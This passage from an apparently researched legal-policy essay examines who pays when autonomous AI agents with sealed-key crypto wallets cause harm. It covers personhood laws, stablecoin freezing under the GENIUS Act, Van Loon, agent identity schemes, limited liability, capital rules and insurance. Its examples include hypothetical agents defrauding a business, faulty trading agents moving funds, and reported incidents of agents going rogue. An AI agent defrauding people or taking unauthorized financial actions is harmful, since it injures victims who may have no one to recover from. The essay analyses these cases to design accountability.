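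A deposit can cover harm without the agent being a legal person. A launcher could lock up the deposit and then die or disappear, and the contract would still pay. A well-designed deposit would help someone harmed by an ownerless agent more than a new legal status would. But a careless launcher has little reason to provide one unless customers demand it or the law requires it.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

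Several American states have instead barred legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI, bodies of water, land and plants. Both laws are also a response to campaigns to give legal rights to nature, and neither sets out who pays when an AI agent causes harm.

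They would probably not affect an AIC or an A-corp, because in both cases the legal person is a company, and these states already recognize companies. Delaware's draft does call the AI agent a "person" where it refers to the AIC's manager. But a Utah court could enforce a debt against the company without accepting that its manager was a person.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from owning property or serving as a company's manager, director or officer, and make their owners or users responsible for the harm they do. It would prevent Manfred from officially managing Aineko, the Ohio company that ClawBank says the agent formed. The bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the session ends on 31 December 2026.

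The main argument for laws that deny AI legal personhood is that people would use it to escape liability. *Of, For, and By the People* (Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, 2017) warns that humans could hide behind electronic persons that courts have no effective way to hold to account. Someone could launch an agent with $1,000, let it take large risks with other people's money and direct every victim to the agent. Air Canada's failed argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told a customer would become a good defence if the chatbot were a legal person.

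Making an AI agent legally liable could let the person who launched it escape liability if the agent's liability replaces theirs. That risk is much smaller if a statute makes the agent liable in addition to any careless human, as employees and employers can both be liable now. California's AB 316 prevents a defendant from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, and a law creating some form of AI personhood could keep that rule. Opponents might fairly answer that once the new status existed, companies would lobby to make the agent the only party liable. The sponsors of Delaware's AIC are already offering a liability shield to attract participants.

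Denying AI agents personhood, however, does not by itself give a victim a human to sue. Ohio's bill would clearly apply to a trading firm that runs its own agent. Its application to a sealed-key agent whose launcher has died would be much less clear, because the victim would have to show that somebody still owned or used the agent. In Idaho, the agent would not be a person, but the same victim would still need to find someone to sue.

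## Can the person be found and the money reached?

A victim who wins in court gets a right to payment, which is worth only as much as they can collect. Suppose an AI agent persuades a small business to send it $200,000 for computer equipment that does not exist. The agent keeps half the money in USDT, a stablecoin from the company Tether, and half in ether. The business has to trace the wallet, find out who is behind it, stop the money from moving, serve court papers, win a judgment and collect. Its chances of recovering the money depend mainly on who can use the agent's key and which currency is in the wallet.

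### From an address to a name

The business knows the address it paid, and the public ledger shows every later payment from that address. Tracing firms look for where the money entered or left an exchange. American exchanges must check their customers' identities, so the business can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the judge for permission to subpoena the exchange. The subpoena gets the business the customer's name and often their bank account details.

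Tracing can fail, for instance when the money passes through a mixer such as Tornado Cash. In 2024 the High Court in London rejected a fraud victim's claim against the Thai exchange Bitkub because the evidence did not show that his stolen USDT had ended up there. Tracing is also expensive, and the bZx customer who lost $800 could not sensibly have paid for it alone.

Sealing an agent's key does not hide the launcher. A new wallet usually needs some cryptocurrency for transaction fees before it can send anything, and the ledger permanently records that first deposit. If it came from the launcher's exchange account, the exchange has the launcher's name. The agent's payments for computing may also lead to a hosting company that has the customer's name. These clues can mislead, since strangers send money to agents too, as Andreessen did with Truth Terminal. A launcher who plans ahead can fund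 the wallet through a mixer and rent computing from a network that takes cryptocurrency and requires no account. Marino and Juels add that the spread of stablecoins may reduce the need to use an exchange.

### Stopping the money

The person who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens sold them within about fifteen minutes, faster than any court could act. A court may also lack the power to freeze the money. In *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal courts cannot freeze a defendant's assets before judgment merely to make sure that money is left to pay damages. They can freeze property that the plaintiff claims to own, such as the coins that the business in the example was tricked into sending. Someone who lost money because an agent traded carelessly has no claim to particular coins, and must usually wait for a judgment unless state law offers an earlier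 remedy.

A freezing order works well against an exchange, which can lock the account the same day. It can also work against a launcher who holds the key, because disobeying a court order can lead to jail. If the key is sealed, nobody can use it to carry out the order.

Stablecoins are the exception. USDT balances are entries in a smart contract that Tether controls. To freeze an address, Tether adds it to a blacklist in that contract, which then rejects every transfer from the address, even one with a valid signature. Tether can therefore freeze the agent's money even though the agent's key is sealed. It can also destroy the frozen tokens and create the same number in a wallet belonging to the victim or a government. Since each token is a claim on Tether's reserves, this returns the money without anyone opening the old wallet.

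Ether and bitcoin have no issuer, so no company can blacklist an address for the whole network. Ethereum rolled back its history after the theft from The DAO, but most of the people running the network had to agree, and they will not do the same over $100,000. The business might recover its USDT but lose its ether. A launcher who knew this could program the agent to convert every stablecoin payment into ether as soon as it arrived.

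Issuers freeze a lot of money. In April 2026 Tether said it had frozen more than $4.4 billion in total, over $2.1 billion of it connected to U.S. authorities. By November the total had passed $7 billion across 73 countries, according to 채 (2026), *테더·트론·체이널리시스, 신고 기다리지 않고 트론 USDT 범죄자금 선제 동결한다*. The analytics firm Elliptic, cited by ForkLog, estimates that issuers, mainly Tether and its competitor Circle, had blacklisted about 5,700 wallets by the end of 2025. For comparison, Americans reported cryptocurrency-related losses of $9.3 billion to the FBI in 2024 alone.

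Those totals count money frozen, not money returned. ForkLog also describes a North Carolina operation in which authorities seized nearly $61 million from fraudsters with Tether's help, and in June 2025 federal prosecutors asked a court to let them take about $225 million in USDT linked to investment scams. The government pursued the money in both cases, so a private victim's quickest route to a freeze is probably the police. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* explains that Tether often acts on requests from law enforcement before formal proceedings begin, and sometimes on its own analysis of suspicious payments.

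Tether wants to act earlier still. On 12 November 2026 it announced a task force with the Tron blockchain and the tracing firm Chainalysis that would freeze suspected criminal funds without waiting for a report, though the task force reportedly has no verified results yet. Only early action is likely to catch a program that can move money in seconds. But a company would then be freezing people's money before any judge has looked at the evidence, and an innocent holder would have to persuade the company to undo it.

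### What the law will require of issuers

The *GENIUS Act* (2025) makes the ability to freeze tokens a condition of issuing a stablecoin in the United States. An approved issuer must have the technology to obey any "lawful order" to seize, freeze, destroy or block its tokens, and must obey it. It also needs procedures for stopping transactions that break federal or state law. According to WilmerHale's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rule for Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026), the act and the main rule from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, both take effect on 18 January 2027.

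The definition of a lawful order suits the government better than private victims. The order must be final, be issued under federal law, and identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity. An emergency freeze may not count as final, because a judge grants it before the case is decided. A state court's order in an ordinary fraud case may not count as issued under federal law. Courts can still use their usual powers to order an issuer within their jurisdiction to freeze tokens, but the business cannot assume that the act obliges the issuer to help.

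Tether is based in El Salvador, so the rules for foreign issuers matter. Exchanges may not offer a foreign stablecoin in the United States unless its issuer is able and willing to comply with lawful orders. From July 2028 they generally may not offer coins from unapproved issuers, although the act makes an exception for some issuers from countries with comparable rules. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the rules on foreign coins are subject to exemptions and waivers. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* that the Treasury proposed in August to extend liability under the act to exchanges, which raised new questions about how they should treat foreign coins.

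The act's limits on offering stablecoins do not apply to transactions through a wallet that an individual uses to keep their own coins. The exemption does not remove the issuer's duty to freeze tokens, so tokens in a private wallet can still be frozen. The exemption might not cover a sealed-key agent's transactions, since no individual has custody of the coins.

An issuer may be able to freeze a wallet without knowing whose it is. The Comptroller's rule leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026). The Treasury proposed rules on both on 8 April 2026 (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). Under that proposal, issuers would generally have to check only customers who deal with them directly, in "primary market" relationships (Morrison Foerster, *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment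 Stablecoin Issuers*).

Another proposal in June took the same approach. Regulators provisionally rejected a duty to identify every holder of the coin as unfeasible (Sanneh, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, 2026). They are probably right, since a stablecoin passes between strangers as cash does. But the issuer that froze the agent's $100,000 would often not know who launched the agent.

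### Serving papers on a wallet

If the business never learns a name, it can ask a court to let it serve legal papers through the wallet. In 2022 thieves took nearly $8 million from LCX, an exchange in Liechtenstein. Its investigators followed some of the money through Tornado Cash to a wallet that held about $1.3 million in USDC, Circle's stablecoin. A New York judge ordered a freeze and allowed LCX's lawyers to serve the unknown defendants by sending a token to the wallet. The token contained a link to the court papers, and the lawyers could see whether anyone clicked on it. Federal judges in Florida have since allowed service by token too.

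American courts accept unusual methods of serving legal papers if they are reasonably likely to inform the people whose rights are at stake. A thief checks a wallet with $1.3 million in it, so sending a token there is a sensible way to reach them. With a sealed-key agent, perhaps only software will ever open the token's link, so a judge would probably want a further attempt to reach a human. Judge Orrick required this in the Ooki DAO case, where the CFTC had to serve two known token holders as well as use the DAO's chat box.

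Suing the coins instead of a person would avoid the need to find a defendant, but the court must first have control of the coins. It can get control of USDT through the issuer, but not of ether under a sealed key.

### Collecting

Once it has a judgment, the business can ask the court to order an exchange to hand over the defendant's balance or a stablecoin issuer to reissue the frozen tokens. If the launcher is liable and has a house or savings, the business can collect from those instead of the wallet. Courts can also order someone who owes money to a losing defendant to pay the winner instead, so a company that pays the agent monthly for advertising might have to pay the business. This is less useful against an agent that gets paid instantly through x402, because its customers never owe it anything for long.

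A launcher who still has the key but claims to have lost it runs a considerable risk of being held in contempt of court. In *FTC v. Affordable Media* (1999), a couple had moved the proceeds of an investment fraud to a trust in the Cook Islands and told the court that they could not get the money back. A federal appeals court upheld the contempt finding against them and warned that people who use such trusts face a particularly high burden in proving that they cannot comply. A launcher who really did seal the key has better evidence than that couple, because the hardware certificate that reassures buyers of the agent's token would also help convince a judge that the launcher cannot open the wallet.

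The hardware protecting an agent's key may not be fully secure. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from several leading kinds of protected hardware. The attack required physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment. A court could in principle order a hosting company to let an expert try something similar on an agent's machine. No court appears to have done so, and the business would first have to find the machine. The attempt might also destroy the only copy of the key. If thieves found the machine first, they could use the same method to take all the agent's money.

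### Van Loon and ownerless code

The Treasury ran into a related problem with Tornado Cash. In August 2022 it sanctioned the service because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The sanctions barred Americans from dealing with any of the listed smart contracts, including at least twenty that nobody could alter. Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favor.

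The sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. As Willett (2024) wrote in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, property must be "capable of being owned", and an owner can normally keep other people out. Tornado Cash's founders gave up control of its pools through a procedure in which more than 1,100 people took part, and after that nobody could stop anyone from using the pools. Even North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force.

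The Treasury's regulations defined property to include contracts and services of any nature, but Willett held that the smart contracts were neither. A contract needs at least two parties, and he found no second party to these. The trial court had compared them to a vending machine, which makes an offer to whoever walks past, but Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. He also held that the code was a tool for providing a service rather than a service itself, because a service involves human effort.

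The Treasury had also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the contracts. The trial court agreed that the DAO had an interest in them because they brought it revenue, according to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*. Willett replied that the fees came from separate, optional contracts that people could still change.

The ruling is narrow. Levin, McDonald and colleagues point out in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that contracts people can change may still be open to sanctions. Willett also did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity that the Treasury could sanction, or whether it had an interest in the code. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, reports that the Treasury accepted the decision only for unchangeable contracts. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the blacklist entirely on 21 March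 2025 (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Notice*, 2025). Keely (2025) reports in *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions* that a Texas judge still permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing the old sanctions.

A sealed-key agent's coins can still have an owner, although a launcher might cite *Van Loon* to argue that they belong to nobody and are beyond the law. That case concerned the Tornado Cash contracts, which are code that anyone could use, whereas only the holder of the key can spend the coins in a wallet. Willett's opinion describes an ordinary wallet the same way. The launcher could reply that no person can use a sealed key, so no person can keep others out. But property can have an owner even when no person can reach it, as gold at the bottom of the sea does. The coins belonged to someone before they entered the wallet, and if the agent obtained them by fraud,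 the victim has a good claim to them. A private victim also does not need the sanctions statute, which only concerns foreign interests.

The decision does bear on a fraudulent smart contract that an agent has published and nobody can change, such as the pyramid scheme in Marino and Juels's scenario. Under Willett's reasoning, the Treasury could blacklist foreign criminals who used the contract, but it could not blacklist the contract itself as property. Willett acknowledged the disadvantages of leaving uncontrollable technology outside the statute, but thought it was up to Congress to change that.

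### Naming someone in advance

Tracing would matter less if every agent came with the name of a responsible person. Several schemes are meant to give agents an identity, but many identify only the software.

ERC-8004, a standard that developers proposed for Ethereum in 2025, gives each agent an entry in a shared registry. The entry links to a file listing the agent's name and services, and companion registries hold customers' ratings and the results of technical checks. These records could help the business avoid a dishonest agent. They would help much less after a fraud, because the registry identifies the entry's owner by a blockchain address, and the owner can transfer the entry to another address.

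"Know your agent" checks are named after banks' "know your customer" checks. Some confirm that an agent is genuine or that a payment company has approved it. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, for example, lets a shop recognize an approved shopping agent by its signature. Others check the identity documents of the developer or the user. A victim can subpoena a company that has checked someone's documents, but a signature that only proves which program sent a message doesn't identify a person.

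Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, records what a user authorized. If the user is present, they sign a "mandate" for the specific goods and price. If the agent will shop alone, they sign one beforehand that sets out what it may buy and under what conditions. This is close to the signed record of intent that Wagman wants, and would help settle a dispute over flights for the wrong weekend. A card issuer knows who its customer is, but if the user pays in cryptocurrency from their own wallet, the mandate may prove only that somebody with a certain key agreed.

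*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier schemes for relying on labels that third parties attach to an agent, because an agent's operator could build up a good reputation and then secretly swap in a malicious model. The paper's four-layer framework records a fingerprint of the model, compares the agent's behaviour with that fingerprint, gives the agent a cryptographic identifier, and connects its actions to a human who has authorized them for a limited time.

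That last layer comes closest to what a victim needs, but the human can use an identifier they created themselves, with no legal name behind it. Ramil and colleagues also exclude protected hardware, so they do not deal with the sealed key. The time limit is still a good idea, because if shops and exchanges refused any agent whose authorization had run out, an abandoned agent would gradually lose its customers.

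| Scheme | What it shows | Does it lead to a legally responsible person? |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 entry | The owner's address, the agent's services and its ratings | No |
| Certificate from protected hardware | Which program is running | No |
| Know-your-agent check of the software | That the agent is genuine or approved | Not by itself |
| Know-your-agent check of the developer or user | That someone has shown identity documents | Yes, usually through a subpoena |
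| AP2 mandate | What the holder of a key authorized | Yes with a card; not necessarily with crypto |
| Ramil and colleagues' delegation layer | Which human key authorized the agent, and until when | Only if someone has checked that human's identity |

Verifying a person's name does not make them liable for an agent. Someone who registered an agent two years ago and then sold it could argue that they are not responsible for its latest fraud. Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identity" for a connection from each action to a human who may be responsible. Thin identity would work better if that person also agreed to accept court papers and answer for the agent until a named successor took over. None of the schemes in the table requires this for a sealed-key agent.

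### Duties on exchanges, hosts and wallet makers

Voluntary schemes will mostly attract honest launchers. Lawmakers could reach more agents by putting duties on the businesses that agents depend on, beginning with exchanges, which already know their customers. When more than €1,000 moves between a European exchange and a private wallet, the exchange must also assess whether its customer owns or controls the wallet. This creates a record linking the wallet to a name, which the business in the example lacks.

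Congress has been more cautious about regulating software. The GENIUS Act's definition of a digital asset service provider excludes people who develop blockchain programs, people who develop wallet software that lets users control their own keys, and people who confirm transactions. The maker of an ordinary wallet toolkit therefore doesn't have the duties the Act places on exchanges. This is reasonable for a programmer who publishes code and never meets its users. It is less reasonable for a company that runs the service an agent uses to make payments, since the company can see and stop those payments.

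Hosting companies get less attention, although they may be the last ones able to stop a sealed-key agent. In January 2024 the U.S. Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities, but the Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule. A narrower duty could cover hosts that rent out protected hardware for agents with wallets. These hosts would keep a verified name for each customer, reveal it only under a court order, and shut an agent down when a court told them to. Hosts cannot see what sealed programs do, so making them pay for frauds they had not heard about would be unfair.

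People have good reasons to object to such records. One user in *Van Loon* had donated to Ukraine through Tornado Cash because he feared Russian hackers, and another began using it after someone connected his cryptocurrency to his home address. The data that companies collect also gets stolen. In 2025 Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support workers to hand over the details of nearly 70,000 customers, including home addresses and images of identity documents. Keeping the names with the host and out of any public registry reduces this danger but does not remove it.

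Launchers can also avoid identity rules by going elsewhere. Marino and Juels list several ways around existing controls, including exchanges in countries without regulation, stablecoins with lax checks, and mixers, and a launcher could find a foreign host just as easily. Identity rules will therefore do little against determined criminals, but they should work better against careless launchers, who don't plan to hide and mostly use the cheapest and most convenient service.

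## Does a liability shield make owners careless?

Identity rules work best on people who have something to lose. A launcher whose name is in every registry can still skip precautions if a court can take only the $5,000 held by the launcher's company. Defenders of the liability shield answer that few people would put money into a risky business without it. Economists and courts have argued about this for decades, mostly over power plants, hazardous waste and taxis, and much of the argument applies to AI agents.

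### The judgment-proof problem

People are judgment-proof if they owe more in damages than a court can take from them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard account of how this affects their behaviour. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost $100,000 the same as one that would cost $30,000, because they lose everything either way.

Let x be the amount an owner spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L the loss. The best level of care for society makes this sum as small as possible:

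x + p(x) × L

Now take an owner who must pay for every accident but has only y, which is less than L. If this owner cares only about average costs, they will minimize a different sum:

x + p(x) × y

An owner who couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause spends too little on preventing it, because each dollar of care saves the owner less than it saves everyone together. An owner with very little money will take no care at all. Owners who couldn't pay in full also start businesses they shouldn't. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric company with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

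A liability shield is less likely to make owners careless under negligence law than under strict liability. Owners who take proper care owe nothing under negligence law, whereas under strict liability taking care only makes them less likely to have to pay.

A liability shield lets rich people become judgment-proof too. A billionaire whose LLC holds $30,000 has the same incentives regarding the LLC's debts as someone with only $30,000. Owners are still liable for their own carelessness, so the shield matters most when a court holds the company liable but not the owner.

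### Ten companies with two taxis each

A New York taxi owned by Seon Cab Corporation hit John Walkovszky. Seon owned two heavily mortgaged taxis, each with the $10,000 of liability insurance that state law required. According to *Corporations* (Lenz and Newman, 1967), William Carlton and two others had organized Seon and nine similar companies.

Seon could not cover Walkovszky's injuries, so Walkovszky also sued Carlton. In 1966 New York's highest court dismissed the claim against Carlton. Courts can make owners pay a company's debts, which is called "piercing the corporate veil", but in New York the victim had to show that the owner was really carrying on the business personally, and showing that the company had too little capital was not enough. Walkovszky could still argue that the ten companies were one enterprise, which might have given him a claim to the other eighteen taxis but not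 to Carlton's own money.

Keating, dissenting in *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, objected that the owners had deliberately underfunded the companies and continually drained their income. He would have made active shareholders liable when a company that serves the public starts with too little money to meet claims certain to arise. He would have excused owners whose company could not afford more insurance or had lost its money in bad times.

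Walkovszky rewrote his complaint, and in *Walkovsky v. Carlton* (1968) the New York Court of Appeals held only that the new version met the requirements of the 1966 decision. He still had to prove its claims at trial.

Seon's other valuable assets were its medallions, the city licences that allow a taxi to operate. Lenz and Newman explain that under the rules of the time, Seon could probably have gone through bankruptcy, kept its medallions and escaped Walkovszky's claim. It therefore had little reason to buy more insurance. Coins under a sealed key are also valuable to the business but out of a creditor's reach.

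Courts in some other states give more weight to thin funding. Open Casebook's *Limited Liability* (2024) explains that they look at a company's capital when it was formed or when it greatly expanded, since a shortage at other times may just mean that business is bad. Even there, victims often lose. In *Baatz v. Arrow Bar* (1990), a couple maimed by a drunk driver sued the owners of the bar that had allegedly served him. South Dakota's Supreme Court ruled for the owners because the couple had no evidence that the bar's capital was inadequate. The bar's bank had obtained a personal guarantee from the owners, which the couple never had a chance to request.

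A launcher could use Carlton's method cheaply by giving each copy of an agent its own wallet and LLC. An agent might also start with enough capital and then take on ten times as much business in a week. A court looking for the moment when the owner chose to expand may not find one.

### Whether shareholders should pay

Open Casebook gives seven arguments for limited liability. The most familiar is that people would not buy small stakes in large projects if they could lose their homes in a lawsuit. Another is that shareholders usually have no say in how the company behaves. A third is that stock markets would work poorly if each shareholder's risk depended on the others' wealth, since plaintiffs would pursue the richest.

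The best-known attack on these arguments is Hansmann and Kraakman's *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*. They would keep limited liability for contract debts, because a lender can charge more interest or demand a guarantee, while someone the company injures by accident can do neither. For torts, shareholders would pay whatever the company could not, each in proportion to their shares. If a hotel fire left $200 million unpaid, an investor with five percent would owe $10 million, whereas partnership law could make the same investor pay the full amount.

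Hansmann and Kraakman's rule largely answers the worry about the stock market, because no holder's share of the debt depends on another holder's wealth. It would also keep a small DAO voter from owing the full amount of a large theft. In response to the worry that liability would discourage investment, they point out that most small businesses can buy insurance. If neither an insurer nor the owners will take on a risk, the business may be surviving only because its victims subsidize it.

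The argument that shareholders lack control suits people who hold a few tokens much better than a launcher who owns the whole company.

Nobody knows how much harm limited liability does. Schley calls it a "phantom problem" because there are so few examples of companies that failed to pay their victims. LoPucki's *Against Limited Liability* cites an estimate that the risks limited liability shifts onto others cost the American economy 20 percent of GDP.

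An insurance executive told Hansmann and Kraakman that Aetna paid out the full coverage on only about 100 claims a year, across some 350,000 business policies. That seems to support Schley, but victims often settle for what they can get. In one of Hansmann and Kraakman's examples, a firm with $60 million in assets and insurance causes $150 million of harm, and the victim sensibly accepts $45 million. The settlement does not exhaust the insurance, so the case would not appear in Aetna's count. Hansmann and Kraakman also cite a study that found unusually rapid growth in the number of small firms in hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980. This suggests that owners set up small companies to avoid liability, but not that those companies had more accidents.

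Collecting proportional shares from token holders would be difficult. Holders who saw a lawsuit coming could move their tokens to someone with no money, so Hansmann and Kraakman would normally hold liable whoever was an owner when the victim sued or, if earlier, when managers learned that claims were very likely. Even then, victims would have only blockchain addresses for many holders, and a court may lack power over holders outside its state, as the court in the bZx case did over Tom Bean.

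LoPucki would have Congress make whoever controls a company liable for its torts, which would avoid thousands of small claims. Whoever was in control at the time of the wrongful act would have to pay, even if the harm came later. If a company has a sealed-key agent and the wrongful act was sealing the key, the launcher would be liable, because the launcher was still in control then.

States have little reason to adopt rules like these. Verstein, a law professor, argues that states competing for incorporation fees benefit from expanding limited liability, even when doing so disproportionately harms victims. Delaware depends heavily on those fees, so it could lose more than most states by adopting such rules.

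### One loss under five arrangements

An invented case shows how much the arrangement matters. A software fault makes a trading agent take $2 million in tokens from a business it has never dealt with and send them to an address nobody can use. The agent's wallet holds $400,000, including $150,000 in a stablecoin that the issuer can freeze and return. In this example, the business proves its claim and lawyers cost nothing.

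If the agent's key is sealed and its launcher is unknown, the business can collect only the stablecoins. If an LLC owns the wallet and can use the key, the business can collect the full $400,000 but nothing from the LLC's owner. A launcher who has no company but has access to the wallet and $700,000 in other assets could pay $1.1 million. A company with $500,000 in total, including the wallet, and $1 million of insurance could pay $1.5 million, and a solvent maker could pay everything.

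Now suppose that a $30,000 precaution, such as a second system that checks large transfers, would cut the yearly chance of this loss from 5 percent to 2 percent. The expected loss would fall from $100,000 to $40,000. The precaution is clearly worth buying because it saves $60,000. But an owner who would lose an amount S in the accident gains only three percent of S, so the owner will buy it only if:

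0.03 × S ≥ $30,000, which means S ≥ $1 million

The table assumes that whoever is liable pays for the loss whether or not they were careless.

| Arrangement | Most the business can collect | Share of the loss | What the precaution saves the person or company deciding | Will they buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed-key agent, unknown launcher | $150,000 | 7.5% | At most $4,500 | No |
| LLC with no capital rule | $400,000 | 20% | $12,000 | No |
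| Launcher without a shield | $1.1 million | 55% | $33,000 | Yes, barely |
| Insured company, fixed premium | $1.5 million | 75% | $15,000 | No |
| Insured company, premium reflects care | $1.5 million | 75% | $45,000 | Yes |
| Solvent maker | $2 million | 100% | $60,000 | Yes |

Even $4,500 is generous for the sealed-key agent, because a launcher who can never withdraw the coins loses nothing when the issuer freezes them.

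The insured company pays the victim more than the launcher without a shield does, but it may be less careful. The precaution reduces the expected loss from its own $500,000 by only $15,000. The insurer bears the next $1 million, so a fair premium, ignoring the insurer's expenses, would be $50,000 without the precaution and $20,000 with it. If the insurer passes on the whole $30,000 saving, the precaution is worth $45,000 to the company, which buys it. The company would also buy it if the insurer passed on only half the saving, but not if the premium stayed the same either way.

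A negligence rule makes the precaution more attractive. Because the precaution costs less than the harm it prevents, a court would probably consider an owner who bought it careful and one who skipped it careless. An owner who bought it would then avoid the whole 5 percent risk of paying, and the threshold for buying it would fall to $600,000. The owner of the LLC and a company with a fixed premium still would not buy it.

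The maker's incentive to take the precaution depends on the victim winning. If courts held makers liable in only one such case out of four, the precaution would save the maker $15,000 on average, and the maker would skip it too. Victims have trouble recovering purely financial losses, so this could easily happen.

Owners also have reasons to be careful that the table leaves out. A company with loyal customers can lose its future profits as well as its assets, and some people take care because they don't want to hurt anyone. But bad publicity does not always hurt an agent's owner, as the case of Lobstar Wilde showed.

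### How much capital to require

A regulator can use a capital rule to make owners careful or to ensure that victims are paid in full, and these goals require different amounts. In the invented case, requiring $1 million of the owner's money is enough to make the owner buy the precaution, but paying the victim in full takes $2 million. The regulator can't choose either amount without knowing the likely losses, and nobody knows them for a new kind of agent.

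Fixed amounts also go out of date. Each of Seon's taxis carried $10,000 of insurance. By 2021 a livery car with up to seven seats needed $100,000 per person and $300,000 per accident, according to NYC TLC's *Vehicle Insurance Requirements* (2021). Consumer prices had risen about eightfold since 1966, so the amount per person had risen only slightly faster than inflation. Hansmann and Kraakman expect regulators to set minimums that suit the smallest and safest firms, which would leave riskier firms underfunded.

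Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that a very high minimum can instead shut out people with few assets who ought to be allowed to take part. A launcher who bought the precaution would impose an expected loss of $40,000 a year. Many launchers could pay that much for the right to operate, but few could set aside $2 million.

When the risks are unknown, it makes more sense to limit how much money the agent can handle to the company's capital than to guess how much capital the company needs. A company with $500,000 could use wallet software that prevents the agent from holding or moving more than $500,000 of other people's money at once. Nobody would have to estimate how often the agent fails. The limit would not contain every harm, though. An agent that breaks into another company's computers can do damage unrelated to the size of its wallet,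 and a fraudulent smart contract can keep collecting money after the agent stops.

The capital also has to stay in the company. Carlton's companies paid out their income, and an agent could send its profits to its owner every night. An owner can also lend money to the company instead of investing it, take its assets as security and be repaid before the victim. Decades after Walkovszky's accident, New York taxi owners were still borrowing so heavily against their medallions that accident victims could not collect. A useful rule would count only money that the owner cannot take back before victims are paid, and would check the amount continuously, which would be easy for a wallet on a public ledger. Delaware's AIC would have a continuing duty of this kind.

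Hansmann and Kraakman think minimum capital requirements work best alongside liability for owners, and they give hazardous waste disposal as an example. In the 1970s, many small firms with little money did this work. A 1976 law required them to have minimum assets or insurance, and after a 1980 law, courts extended liability to some parent companies, lenders and customers. Hansmann and Kraakman say the industry then shifted to fewer, larger and better-funded firms, though another scholar they cite concluded that the 1980 law had made firms smaller.

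### Whether insurers cover AI agents

Older business insurance policies often neither mention nor exclude AI, which the industry calls "silent AI". Insurers are now replacing that silence with exclusions, which Fenwick discusses in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*. In August, Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*.

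In an interview for Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026), insurance specialist Erin Kenneally says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. Her company plans to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risk, so she benefits if they worry about it, but the rest of the trade press describes the same trend.

Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the new exclusions cover. American courts often read the phrase "arising out of" broadly. A company with human staff could argue that AI played only a small part in a mistake, but a company run by an AI agent could hardly make that argument about anything it does. If such an exclusion applied to the insured company in the invented case, the victim would recover $500,000 instead of $1.5 million.

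Cyber insurance may not fill the gap. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that cyber insurers have spent years defining what counts as a hack, and that AI agents are raising new questions about the definition. Unlike the AIXBT theft, Lobstar Wilde's gift doesn't look like a hack, because no intruder caused it.

Some insurance for agents is becoming available. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, has raised $10 million to monitor all the AI agents a company runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that watches the agent can reward care with a lower premium, which is what the insured company in the table needs. However, ten $1 million claims would use up everything Harbor has raised.

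Insurers also have to know which precautions work. Hinton reports a finding that standard cyber controls did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents. If that is right, an insurer that bases premiums on a company's passwords and backups will mostly reward precautions that do not help with AI incidents.

### Making insurance compulsory

Owners whose assets wouldn't cover the harm they might cause have little reason to buy insurance, although their victims need it most. The insured company in the example loses its whole $500,000 in a $2 million accident with or without its $1 million policy, so for an accident that large, the premium protects only the victim. Full cover would cost the company $100,000 a year, while its own expected loss without insurance is $25,000. Shavell shows that many owners in this position will rationally go uninsured, and that compulsory insurance would make them face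 the full expected cost of their business. Some would then decide not to launch the agent.

But compulsory insurance can make owners less careful if insurers cannot see what the owners do. Suppose the precaution cost $10,000 instead of $30,000. An uninsured company with $500,000 would buy it to save $15,000. If the law forced the company to buy full cover at a fixed premium, the company would save nothing by taking the precaution and would skip it.

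Shavell expects insurers to be better at checking safety devices than behaviour, which is encouraging for AI agents. An insurer can verify a spending cap or a pause button and can read the wallet's transactions on the ledger. It will have more trouble telling whether anyone reads the agent's logs, or whether a recent model update made the agent take excessive risks. A policy could require the company to report every change of model, and could suspend new business until the insurer had tested the new model. If the company broke that condition, the insurer should still have to pay the victim, but could then recover the money from the company.

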